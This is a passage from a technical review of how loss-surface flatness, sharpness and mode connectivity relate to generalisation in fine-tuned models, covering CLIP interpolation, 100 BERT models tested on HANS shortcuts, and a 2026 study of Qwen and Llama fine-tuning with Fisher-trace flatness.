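where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the layer's Hessian $H$ and $a$ is a positive number other than 1. At $a=2$, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give $-0.69$, while 1.9 and 0.1 give $-0.10$, which counts as sharper despite the equal trace. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same number changes nothing, so the measure ignores any flattening that affects every direction equally. Zhang, Sun and Liu report strong correlations with generalisation. The CLIP pool would be a demanding test, because a measure that mainly reflected the learning rate would again rank the models wrongly under shift.

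### Sharpness one layer at a time

Measuring a whole network at once could hide a problem in a single layer. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) examines nine fine-tuned CLIP models to find out why WiSE-FT sometimes fails. WiSE-FT was considered to have failed if no point between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights was more accurate on ImageNet-A than the pretrained model.

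He measured sharpness on ImageNet-A itself, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues used training images. His results therefore describe the shape of the loss surface on shifted test data, and his method needs labelled images from the shifted distribution. Sharpness of the whole network again failed to predict accuracy, and flatter models did worse.

For the layer-by-layer version, he added noise to one layer of the fine-tuned model, interpolated the whole model with the pretrained one and recorded the sharpness along the way. In two models for which WiSE-FT failed, at least one layer had almost no sharpness at the pretrained end of the line. In two models for which it worked well, such a layer appeared at the point of highest accuracy. In all four, moving further towards the fine-tuned weights stopped helping where at least one layer had near-zero sharpness.

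The explanation remains uncertain. Sharpness is the rise in loss caused by noise, so it can be close to zero either because the layer is in a broad region of low loss or because the predictions are already so poor that noise hardly makes them worse. Reporting the loss alongside sharpness would help distinguish these cases.

Abdollahpoorrostam also set a random half of the weights to zero in the suspect layers, those with almost no sharpness, before interpolating. This prevented the collapse in accuracy in two models for which WiSE-FT had failed. Zeroing weights removes part of what fine-tuning changed, so the improvement could come from weakening the update overall. Doing the same to other layers would test whether the suspect layers are special. Detailed layer measurements cover only four models, so the result is promising but not yet a reliable way to predict when interpolation will work.

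## BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs, where equal loss hides different rules

The fine-tuned CLIP models differed in learning rate and other settings, which may account for much of their spread on shifted images. BERT models can differ just as widely when only the random seed changes. In one set of 100 such models, all reached almost the same accuracy on MNLI, but on one unfamiliar kind of sentence pair, the worst model got 5% right and the best got more than half.

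### A task with a shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. The MNLI dataset labels a pair entailment if it does, contradiction if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and neutral otherwise. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

A model can do well on many of these pairs by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to detect shortcuts of this kind. Word overlap gives the right answer for the first pair below and the wrong one for the second:

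| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Answer from word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not entailment | Entailment |

Training on MNLI does little to discourage the shortcut. Of its about 393,000 training pairs, 2,158 support the shortcut and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can get them right with a second shortcut about negation. Even a loss of 5 on each of the 261 pairs would add only about 0.003 to the average training loss.

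The shortcut resembles the weight $b$ in the two-weight regression, which the training loss barely constrained, and HANS corresponds to the new inputs that exposed the error. McCoy and colleagues also found that adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe, as one would expect if missing examples caused them.

HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, with 10,000 for each of three shortcuts. The first shortcut is word overlap. The second treats any run of consecutive words in the premise as implied by it, and the third does the same for any complete phrase or clause. The third fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply "The artist slept". Each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its pairs. HANS counts both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "not entailment", so random guessing scores 50%. Below, HANS overlap accuracy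 means accuracy on the 5,000 pairs that word overlap gets wrong, where a model that always used that shortcut would score 0%.

### One hundred models and one changed seed

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each. Every run started from the same BERT weights, but the random seed changed the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

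| Test pairs | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these, premise with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Of these, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Sampling noise cannot explain the spread on HANS, because 5,000 independent pairs would give a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points. On MNLI, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the development pairs on average, so the 100 models would have looked nearly identical on MNLI alone.

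McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so the seed determines more or less arbitrarily where it ends. They did not test this by measuring the surface.

### Barrier height and convexity gap

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same 100 models and computed the loss along straight lines between them. They used two measures of how far a rise in loss separates two models. Barrier height compares the loss at each point on the line with what one would expect from the two ends:

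$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\alpha L(\theta_1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big]$$

The convexity gap is the largest barrier height on any part of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\gamma,\beta\le1}\mathrm{BH}\big(\gamma\theta_1+(1-\gamma)\theta_2,\;\beta\theta_1+(1-\beta)\theta_2\big)$$

Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.50, 0.40, 0.46, 0.40 and 0.50. Both ends have a loss of 0.50, so the expected loss is 0.50 all along the line. No point is above that, so the barrier height is 0. Between the second and fourth points, the expected loss is 0.40 but the loss in the middle is 0.46, so the barrier height there is 0.06. No other part of the line has a larger one, so the convexity gap is 0.06.

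The line in this example crosses two dips with a low ridge between them. Barrier height does not reflect the ridge because the two models are on the outer slopes, where the loss is higher than on the ridge. This can easily happen with fine-tuned models, since weights between two of them often have a lower loss than either. If the convexity gap is zero, the loss is convex along the line and there is only one dip.

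Juneja and colleagues call a region an $\epsilon$-convex basin if no weighted average of points in it has a loss more than $\epsilon$ above the weighted average of their losses. Checking the lines between pairs of models does not establish this for a whole group. On planes through three models, Juneja and colleagues found an area of higher loss in the middle even when all three behaved alike on HANS, though it was larger when they did not.

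### Two clusters

Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap between every pair of models, using the loss on the MNLI development set. They then clustered the models so that those with small gaps between them fell in the same group. The clustering used no HANS data, yet the two groups differed clearly on HANS.

| Cluster | Models | MNLI accuracy | HANS overlap accuracy | Standard deviation on HANS overlap |
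|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% | 11.0 points |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% | 3.3 points |

The larger cluster does better, but its average is still well below the 50% that guessing would give. On the pairs built to defeat the clause shortcut, the smaller cluster tends to do better. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger cluster have learned a shortcut based on sentence structure, while those in the smaller cluster treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words. If so, the two basins contain different imperfect rules.

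*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), which reuses the 100 models, overstates the match between basin and HANS score when it calls dividing the models by one or the other "essentially equivalent". The best model in the smaller cluster scored about 16% on the overlap pairs, and if scores in the larger cluster follow a bell curve, eight or nine of its models scored below that. The figures in the table also imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in HANS overlap accuracy. Most of the variation is between models in the larger cluster, and no large barrier separates those models.

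The clusters also differ in accuracy on MNLI itself, by half a percentage point. That is only about 50 of the 9,815 development pairs, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. MNLI accuracy therefore gives some information about which cluster a model belongs to, although few people would reject a model over such a small difference.

Longer training does not seem to move all the models into one cluster. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned another 100 BERT models on QQP, a set of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, and compared them at three stages of training. Some models near the boundary between the clusters moved towards the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster moved further into it.

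### A curved path with nearly constant loss

The clearest evidence that the MNLI and HANS loss surfaces differ comes from comparing two routes between a model that relies on word overlap and one that does better on HANS. For the straight route, Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst models on the HANS overlap pairs and drew lines between them. MNLI loss had a barrier along the lines from a good model to a bad one, but HANS loss had no corresponding peak.

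They then looked for a way around the barrier by fitting a path between one pair of models, made of straight segments joined at four bends. The two models stayed fixed while training adjusted the weights at the bends to keep the loss low along the whole path. The fit took about 720 training steps with 128 examples each. Along this path, the MNLI loss was nearly constant, but the HANS overlap loss rose to a peak between the two models.

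| Path from a shortcut model to a better one | MNLI loss | HANS overlap loss |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Rises to a peak | No corresponding peak |
| Curved | Nearly constant | Rises to a peak |

The MNLI loss barely changed along the curved path, although the model's behaviour on HANS got much worse and then recovered. The weight $b$ in the regression also gave a flat direction, but that one was a straight line. Here the low-loss region bends, so small steps away from either model in a fixed direction could miss it.

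It is less certain whether MNLI training loss, development loss or both were flat along the path. Juneja and colleagues refer to "constant training loss" and to near-constant in-distribution loss, but do not state which MNLI examples they used to fit the path or plot the loss. If they fitted the path on training examples and plotted the development loss, both losses are probably flat along it. If they used the same examples for both steps, the loss on other MNLI examples could be higher. They fitted the path only for low MNLI loss, so in either case it shows that weights with nearly equal loss on one set of MNLI examples can differ greatly on HANS.

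The experiment covers one curve between one pair of models, and ordinary training did not produce the models in the middle of the curve. It shows that such weights exist but not how often fine-tuning ends there. Juneja and colleagues find it notable that gradient descent reaches the better models at all, given how many shortcut models the low-loss region contains.

The plot of the curve also shows loss, not accuracy, so some of the peak could come from greater confidence in wrong answers. On straight lines between two shortcut models, the HANS loss fell well below its value at either end, but accuracy did not consistently rise. The models in between may have been less confident in their wrong answers.

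### Sharpness and the wider training surface

Juneja and colleagues tested whether shortcut models have sharper minima, which would make them easy to detect. Sharpness predicted HANS overlap accuracy poorly, and much less well than cluster membership did. They computed it on the MNLI development set with the measure from Keskar and colleagues, which searches for the highest loss in a small box around the weights. They report using 32,768 samples, more than three times as many as the set contains, so examples must have been repeated.

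Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a similar test on training examples. They picked 50 of the 100 models at random and compared their adaptive sharpness with their errors on MNLI and on three parts of HANS. Adaptive sharpness allows for the scale of each weight. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.04 and was sometimes slightly negative, with or without logit normalisation. At 0.04, the sharper model had the higher error in 52% of pairs. With 50 models, chance alone would produce correlations of about 0.1 in either direction.

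The BERT models all had the same learning rate, so this test is in one respect cleaner than the one on CLIP, where the learning rate influenced both sharpness and accuracy. Sharpness had no visible relation to error among the BERT models, but they may have differed too little in sharpness for a weak relation to show up.

The training surface does contain some of the missing information, however. Juneja and colleagues repeated the clustering with convexity gaps computed on the training loss alone. They placed each model according to its distances from the centres of the two clusters and compared this position with its HANS overlap accuracy. The figures in the conference version of the paper, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2023), give the strength of the correlation for this and other ways of measuring how far apart two models are:

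| Separation between models | Size of correlation with HANS overlap accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convexity gap, training loss | 0.70 |
| Area under the loss curve, development loss | 0.67 |
| Straight-line distance between the weights | 0.60 |
| Barrier height, development loss | 0.50 |

A correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variance, so training data alone can help identify models that will fail on HANS. The useful information is in how the minima are arranged relative to one another, not in how sharp each one is. Measuring that arrangement requires many fine-tuned models, because a barrier lies between two models. The clusters are also unlabelled, so someone still has to test a few models on a dataset like HANS to learn which cluster is better.

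The third row of the table complicates the explanation. The distance between weights, which is calculated without using the loss, predicts HANS accuracy better than barrier height does and nearly as well as the convexity gap. Juneja and colleagues accept that distance might matter most, with the basins forcing the models apart. They also found that the convexity gap grows with distance at different rates within and between clusters, so the gap is not just another measure of distance.

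### Other tasks and other models

The pattern is weaker outside MNLI, and QQP is not a clear example of equal performance hiding different rules. Juneja and colleagues again found two clusters on QQP and tested them on PAWS-QQP, a set of question pairs with reordered words. The clusters' F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed duplicates, were 0.436 and 0.424 on PAWS-QQP and 0.879 and 0.872 on ordinary QQP pairs. The gap on PAWS-QQP is small, and relative to the spread within the larger cluster, the clusters differed more on the ordinary pairs.

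For CoLA, the set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, all the large convexity gaps involved the same one of the 48 models. This isolated model was also the best of the 48 on sentences from linguistics papers that the training set did not draw on. If isolation and generalisation were unrelated, the isolated model would be either the best or the worst about 4% of the time, so a coincidence is unlikely but not very unlikely. On MNLI, by contrast, the smaller cluster was worse.

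RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, did much better on the HANS overlap pairs. Its fine-tuned copies had convexity gaps about as large as BERT's but formed no clear clusters. A large gap between two models therefore does not show that one of them relies on word overlap.

Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's classifier on its own before fine-tuning the whole network. Training only the classifier is a convex problem, so all the runs start full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. Most of the barriers disappeared, but the spread of HANS overlap scores changed only slightly. If barriers were the main reason for the spread, removing them should have had a larger effect.

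Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, found no barriers between fully fine-tuned models in a similar setting. They fine-tuned T5, a Google model that handles every task as text generation, on MNLI with different data orders and different starting noise, and accuracy stayed level along straight lines between the resulting models. When they instead trained adapters, which are small modules inside an otherwise frozen network, accuracy dropped sharply along straight lines between models with different starting weights, but not along a fitted curve.

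The T5 and BERT results may conflict less than they seem to. Qin and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, which could easily miss a small cluster. If 12% of T5 models were in a separate basin, as with BERT, there would be about a 50% chance that none of three random pairs spanned both basins. They also did not test on HANS, so the T5 models could share one basin and still follow different rules, as the 88 BERT models in the larger cluster do.

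The measurements are limited to 11 points per path, with the loss at each point averaged over 512 examples. The convexity gap is the largest of 165 comparisons between points on a path, so noise tends to inflate it. But halving the sample to 256 examples did not change any model's cluster, which suggests that noise did not create the clusters. Juneja and colleagues also looked for a way to remove the barriers by reordering BERT's units, but found none.

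They also used the MNLI development set both to form the clusters and to measure MNLI accuracy, because the test set's labels are not public. This makes the link between clusters and MNLI accuracy less trustworthy, but it does not affect the link with HANS, which has separate examples.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a shortcut

On MNLI, BERT learns the shortcut during fine-tuning. A model can also learn a shortcut in earlier training, and researchers often try to remove it by fine-tuning on data without the shortcut. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tested this on image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They trained networks on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images with and without a small added box whose position indicated the class, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes.

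To find out what the networks relied on, Lubana and colleagues changed one part of the image at a time. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes leave both models' loss unaffected. These are the accuracies for a ResNet-18 when 60% of the original training images had a box:

| Training on clean images | No box | Correct box | Box in a random place | Correct box, random picture |
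|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so a network that ignored the box would score about 10%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two networks still followed the box most of the time, even when it contradicted the picture. This doesn't show in their accuracy on clean images, which was slightly higher than that of the network that had stopped using the box.

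When networks were fine-tuned with small or medium learning rates, the straight line between their starting and final weights generally had no loss barrier on images with boxes. A large learning rate produced a barrier and removed the networks' reliance on the box, but it also risks destroying useful features. Fine-tuning also produced a barrier and removed this reliance when the box had always identified the class in the original training data. Those networks had learned nothing about the pictures, so they had to learn a new rule to fit the clean images.

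Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line connects two models, even after reordering their units, the models must rely on different features. The connectivity-based method in the table applies this idea by adding two terms to training on clean images. The first raises the loss on images with boxes at random points on the straight line back to the starting weights. The second makes the network's internal features more similar for images with and without boxes. The method requires images with the box, so someone has to know about the shortcut beforehand. Lubana and colleagues report that both terms were necessary, so the barrier alone does not explain the improvement.

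The converse of the conjecture does not hold, because two linear models can fit the same data exactly using different features, and every model on the line between them also fits the data. Curved paths are even weaker evidence of shared rules. Lubana and colleagues show that in a large enough network, some low-loss path connects any two minima, and they found simple curves between networks that used the box and networks that did not. The curve between the two BERT models is therefore expected, and only the peak in HANS loss along it is informative.

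### How small differences early in training separate models

It may seem odd that a random seed could decide which rule a model learns. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how small a difference is enough to send two training runs to separate basins:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step and copy it.
2. Add a small change to the weights of one copy.
3. Finish training both copies on the same examples in the same order.
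4. Measure the barrier in training loss on the straight line between them.

When a small ResNet was trained from random weights on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. The same change made after 0.5% of training had much less effect. The seeds in the BERT experiment changed every starting weight of the classifier and the whole order of the data, a far larger disturbance.

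Pretrained networks were much more stable, but not equally so. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. Changes made early in fine-tuning always led to larger barriers than changes made later. On RTE and on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the barriers were largest for the model with the most pretraining. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on school mathematics problems.

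Juneja and colleagues suggested that longer pretraining might explain why RoBERTa formed no clear clusters. These experiments cast doubt on that explanation, because longer pretraining sometimes made the runs separate more. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and settings, and either could be responsible.

The distance between weights also had little or no correlation with barrier height in the fine-tuned language models, whereas in image networks trained from random weights, larger distances went with higher barriers. Kwok and colleagues found that models with higher barriers between them tended to have less similar internal features, which fits the idea that the barriers separate different functions. They did not test the models on anything like HANS, so it is still unclear how often such a small push changes the rule a model follows as well as the basin it ends in.

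## Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on business tasks

Companies fine-tune language models to write answers, summaries and reports, which are harder to score than a choice between three labels. Developers therefore often pick the model with the lowest held-out loss and assume that it also writes the best answers. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge tested this assumption in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study done at Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. They also measured flatness to find out whether it helps predict answer quality once the loss is known.

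### Models, tasks and judges

The study covers two model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3, and four datasets from Baseten's customers, labelled security, leasing, support and docs. In the main comparison, O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion weights, in 224 runs, varying the learning rate and batch size. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples. Some runs used LoRA and others used full fine-tuning, which reached slightly lower losses. Across all nine models in the wider study, LoRA typically achieved 98% of the reduction in loss that full fine-tuning did.

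They then measured loss and quality on the same 200 held-out examples from each dataset. The loss is the average cross-entropy per token (a word or part of a word) of the reference answer, with the model given the correct text before each token. To measure quality, they had the model write its own answer, and GPT-5.5 graded it by criteria agreed with the customer. On leasing, for instance, the score is the share of answers that pass a check for critical errors.

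The training answers had to meet the same criteria. A model drafted each answer, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. This leaves few bad answers in the data, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain any mismatch. But the judge is not independent of the training data, because the fine-tuned models learn to imitate answers that have already passed. As a separate check, O'Neill and colleagues used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows general instructions that a program can verify, such as writing a minimum number of words.

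### The Fisher trace

O'Neill and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian from gradients, without computing any second derivatives. Let $p_k$ be the model's probability for token $k$ at some position, and $g_k=\nabla\log p_k$ the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the weights. The method relies on an identity that takes four steps:

1. The Hessian of the loss on token $k$, which is $-\log p_k$, equals $g_kg_k^{T}-\nabla^2p_k/p_k$.
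2. Averaging over tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities multiplies each term by $p_k$, so the second part becomes $-\sum_k\nabla^2p_k$.
3. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their second derivatives add up to zero and this part disappears.
4. What remains is the Fisher information $F=\mathbb{E}[g_kg_k^{T}]$, and its trace is the average squared length of the gradient:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{k\sim p}\,\lVert\nabla\log p_k\rVert^2$$

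To estimate flatness, the researchers took 16 test examples and chose four positions in each answer. At each position, they drew one token from the model's predictions and ran one backward pass to compute the gradient. Their measure of flatness is the average squared length of the gradient over these 64 passes, divided by the number of trained weights. A low value means a flat region.

The estimate can be noisy when a model is confident. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the model gives one of them a probability of 0.99, and the only weight is the score that separates them. The true value is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of draws that pick the unlikely token. There is a 53% chance that this token would not appear in 64 draws, and the estimate would then be 0.0001. The error is probably less extreme for a real answer, which has many positions with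 different levels of confidence. O'Neill and colleagues also used the same positions and random seeds for every model, which should make comparisons steadier. The remaining noise would still weaken any correlation between flatness and quality.

The Fisher trace equals the trace of the Hessian only if the model's probabilities match those of the data. A fine-tuned model's probabilities do not match exactly, so O'Neill and colleagues treat the Fisher trace as a proxy for curvature. For LoRA runs, the Fisher trace covers only the added matrices, so it cannot be compared with the trace from full fine-tuning.

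These traces come from test examples, whereas most of the sharpness measurements on fine-tuned CLIP models used training images. They are therefore more relevant to the shift argument for flat minima, in which the curvature of the test surface determines how much damage the shift does. If flatness fails to predict quality here, the reason cannot be a difference between training and test curvature. That difference could be largest after many epochs, when a model may be much more confident on examples it has memorised than on new ones.

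However, at the position it measures, the formula uses a token drawn from the model's predictions instead of the correct token. A model that is confidently wrong on test examples can therefore have a low trace, like the overconfident two-class classifier, whose test surface was steep but nearly straight. The trace describes how sensitive the model's predictions on test inputs are to its weights, so the height and slope of the test loss have to be measured separately.

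### Loss and flatness within one recipe

O'Neill and colleagues compared runs with the same model, dataset and tuning method, so only the learning rate and batch size varied. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, partly because a reference answer has about 3,000 tokens in docs and fewer than 170 in support. They therefore put the scores for each model and dataset on a common scale before combining the four datasets. They also dropped four docs runs whose output did not end properly, leaving 220 runs.

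Lower held-out loss went with higher judged quality for both models and both tuning methods. The rank correlation ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. The correlation was negative in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, tuning method and dataset. The two exceptions were full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on leasing and on support, which each had eight runs and little variation in loss.

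Failed runs may partly explain the stronger correlations. The planned grid for these two models contains exactly 224 runs, so the comparison seems to include 16 Llama runs at the highest LoRA learning rate whose loss never fell below the original model's. Almost any measure could separate these from successful runs. The loss may be a less reliable guide among the runs that a developer would seriously consider.

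Loss is also a poor guide for choosing between model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks, but the judges scored the Llama models lower.

Across the nine models before fine-tuning, the trace per weight, which is lower in flatter regions, had a correlation of −0.90 with judged quality, compared with −0.35 for loss. But larger models had both lower traces per weight and better answers. After O'Neill and colleagues accounted for size, the correlation between trace and quality shrank to about −0.15.

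Within a fine-tuning recipe, the trace predicted quality less well than the loss did in all four groups, and for full fine-tuning of Llama the sharper models tended to do better. The trace fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, strongly in full fine-tuning and weakly with LoRA. Raising this ratio therefore moved models to flatter regions without reliably improving their answers.

### Pairs with equal held-out loss

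These correlations do not control for loss, so O'Neill and colleagues also compared pairs of runs whose held-out losses differed by less than 0.01. The flatter model had the higher judged score in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group.

The highest figure, 17 of 22 pairs, comes from full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B. If flatness made no difference, the probability of 17 or more wins would be about 0.008. However, this calculation assumes the pairs are independent, although one run can belong to several pairs, and the figure is the best of four groups. The matching is also loose for support, where a difference of 0.01 is a noticeable part of Qwen3-8B's loss, which was only about 0.14 even after eight epochs. Flatness may be weakly related to quality at equal loss, but these pairs do not establish it.

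A stronger relation appeared when the optimiser changed. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, scales the step for each weight separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the step about equally large in every direction the matrix can act on. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B with each optimiser on each dataset. For each combination they kept the run with the lowest held-out loss, which gave eight models.

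Muon's losses were lower by at most 0.012, and its traces were lower by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8. Judged task quality was about the same for both optimisers, but the Muon model scored higher on IFEval for every dataset, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the eight models, the IFEval score had a correlation of −0.71 with the trace and −0.36 with held-out loss.

If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 6% of the time with eight models. The models also come in pairs from four datasets, so differences between the datasets may contribute to the correlation. More importantly, Muon changes the whole course of training, so it could preserve general abilities and lead to flatter regions for separate reasons, just as the learning rate affected both flatness and accuracy in the CLIP models.

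### Flatness at equal pretraining loss

O'Neill and colleagues regard changing the optimiser as their clearest test of an earlier claim about pretraining. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that among models with the same pretraining loss, the flatter ones adapt better to new tasks.

They generated text from known sources, such as an artificial grammar, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss and supply unlimited new text. The models learned to fill in masked words. Liu and colleagues then tested most of them by training a simple classifier on their internal features, for example to recover part of a sentence's grammatical structure. They found three ways to change the result without much change in pretraining loss:

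- **Longer training.** After the loss had levelled off, further training lowered the trace of the Hessian and raised accuracy on the new task, by 1.6 percentage points on text from the grammar and 4.0 on text from a second source.
- **Larger models.** As the model grew, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.
- **A different training objective.** One model had an extra objective designed to make its features less useful. Its trace was 19.3 and its accuracy 50.2%, compared with 8.0 and 55.7% for a normally trained model with the same loss of 3.20.

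Their explanation starts from the noise in SGD. Even a perfect language model cannot predict the next word with certainty, so its gradients still vary from batch to batch at the minimum. When the model's probabilities are exactly right, the covariance of this noise equals the Hessian, which is the condition $C=H$ from Takeuchi's criterion. Liu and colleagues prove that if the minima form a connected surface, SGD with a very small learning rate drifts along it towards a lower Hessian trace.

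The theorem explains why longer training should flatten the model, but not why a flatter model should adapt better. To study the second question, Liu and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that fills in a missing bracket. One solution counts the unmatched brackets, and others memorise the answers with random features. They proved that the flattest solution uses features that carry over to counting brackets in new sequences.

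This proof is the paper's most direct evidence that flatness itself can favour useful features, but it covers only one very simple task. In the experiments, something else always changed along with flatness. For example, the extra objective was designed to damage the features and could have done so whether or not the region was flat.

The setting also differs from ordinary overfitting because, with unlimited new text, the training and held-out losses are almost equal. Flatness therefore cannot help by closing a gap between them, but it may improve performance on other tasks. This makes the result more relevant to the IFEval scores than to judged quality on the customer tasks. Consistent with this, flatness was more closely related to the IFEval scores.

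### What repeated epochs do

In the epoch study, O'Neill and colleagues trained on the same 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs. Each number of epochs was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. They trained both 8-billion-parameter models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and also included a smaller Qwen model.

Held-out loss reached its minimum within about two epochs and then rose until the eighth in every combination of model, tuning method and dataset. On the harder tasks, it ended 40% to 120% above its minimum. The smaller model overfitted even more.

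The judged scores did not show the general decline that the loss would suggest. O'Neill and colleagues write in one place that quality held or rose up to eight epochs, and in another that it did not improve. They also report the held-out loss, which Mosbach and colleagues did not do for the long BERT runs on RTE, where accuracy stayed level.

General instruction following declined more. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations. With full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on support, the score dropped from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Part of this decline came from the learning rate. In another run on support, O'Neill and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for eight epochs instead of lowering it. The held-out loss was 0.13, compared with 0.14 under the usual schedule, but the IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. Two models with almost the same loss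 on their own task can therefore differ greatly in other abilities.

In the epoch study, sharper models tended to have higher task scores (correlation 0.34) and lower IFEval scores (correlation −0.19 after accounting for loss). The number of epochs could explain both. If longer training raises the trace and also fits the model more closely to its task, sharpness will correlate with better task scores even if it does nothing to improve them.

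O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether more data would allow longer training. They used LoRA on three of the datasets, with 10,000 and 15,000 examples and up to four epochs. For the same number of training steps, fewer passes over 10,000 examples gave a lower held-out loss than more passes over 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. This is good evidence that repetition itself causes part of the overfitting.

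Fresh data lowered the loss but hardly changed the best number of epochs. In all 12 comparisons that used more data, four epochs gave a higher loss than the better of one and two. IFEval scores also fell between one and four epochs in ten of these comparisons, and the average drop across all 12 was 0.15. Each IFEval score comes from only 50 prompts, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

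### Why loss and task score can part

Held-out loss depends on the probability the model gives to one particular answer, whereas a judge may accept many different answers. Suppose half of the reference answers begin "Thanks" and half begin "Thank you", and the judge accepts both. A model that gives each wording a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 at the point where they differ. If repeated training raises the probability of one wording to 0.95, the average loss rises to 1.52. The model still writes an acceptable opening every time, so its judged score stays the same.

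The opposite can happen when a small part of an answer matters a lot. For example, a model might get one digit of the rent wrong in a 1,000-token answer about a lease. If the correct digit has a probability of 0.007, it adds about 5 to the total loss but only 0.005 to the average per token. That is half the difference that O'Neill and colleagues allowed between matched pairs, yet getting the rent wrong could be a critical error.

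The model also works from different text under the two measures. During the loss calculation, it predicts each token from the correct preceding text, even if it would have written something else. When it writes its own answer, it continues from what it has already written, so an early mistake can lead to others.

Overconfidence is a likely reason for the rising loss in the epoch study, since it can greatly increase the loss without changing which token gets the highest probability. One could test this by dividing the model's output scores by a constant, chosen on separate held-out data, before converting them to probabilities, which lowers confidence but keeps the ranking of the tokens. If the loss after eight epochs then fell close to its level after two, overconfidence would explain most of the rise. O'Neill and colleagues do not report such a test.

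This could also explain why loss was a useful guide in the main comparison. Each of those runs saw every example only once, so a high loss mostly meant that the model had learned the task badly. After eight epochs, a high loss can mean that the model has learned the task but puts too much probability on one particular wording. The judge's link to the training data may add to the difference, because memorising the style of answers that passed could help the model pass again.

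### Methods that seek flat minima with LoRA

Other researchers have changed LoRA training to favour flat regions, and report better results. *Flat-LoRA* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that LoRA can move the weights in only a few directions. For example, if the loss is $0.01u^2+100v^2$ and LoRA can change $u$ but not $v$, the curvature is 0.02 along $u$ and 200 along $v$. The minimum is then flat in the direction LoRA can move but sharp in the full space of weights.

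Their method adds random noise to all the weights at every training step, including the frozen ones, and updates the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ to keep the loss low despite the noise:

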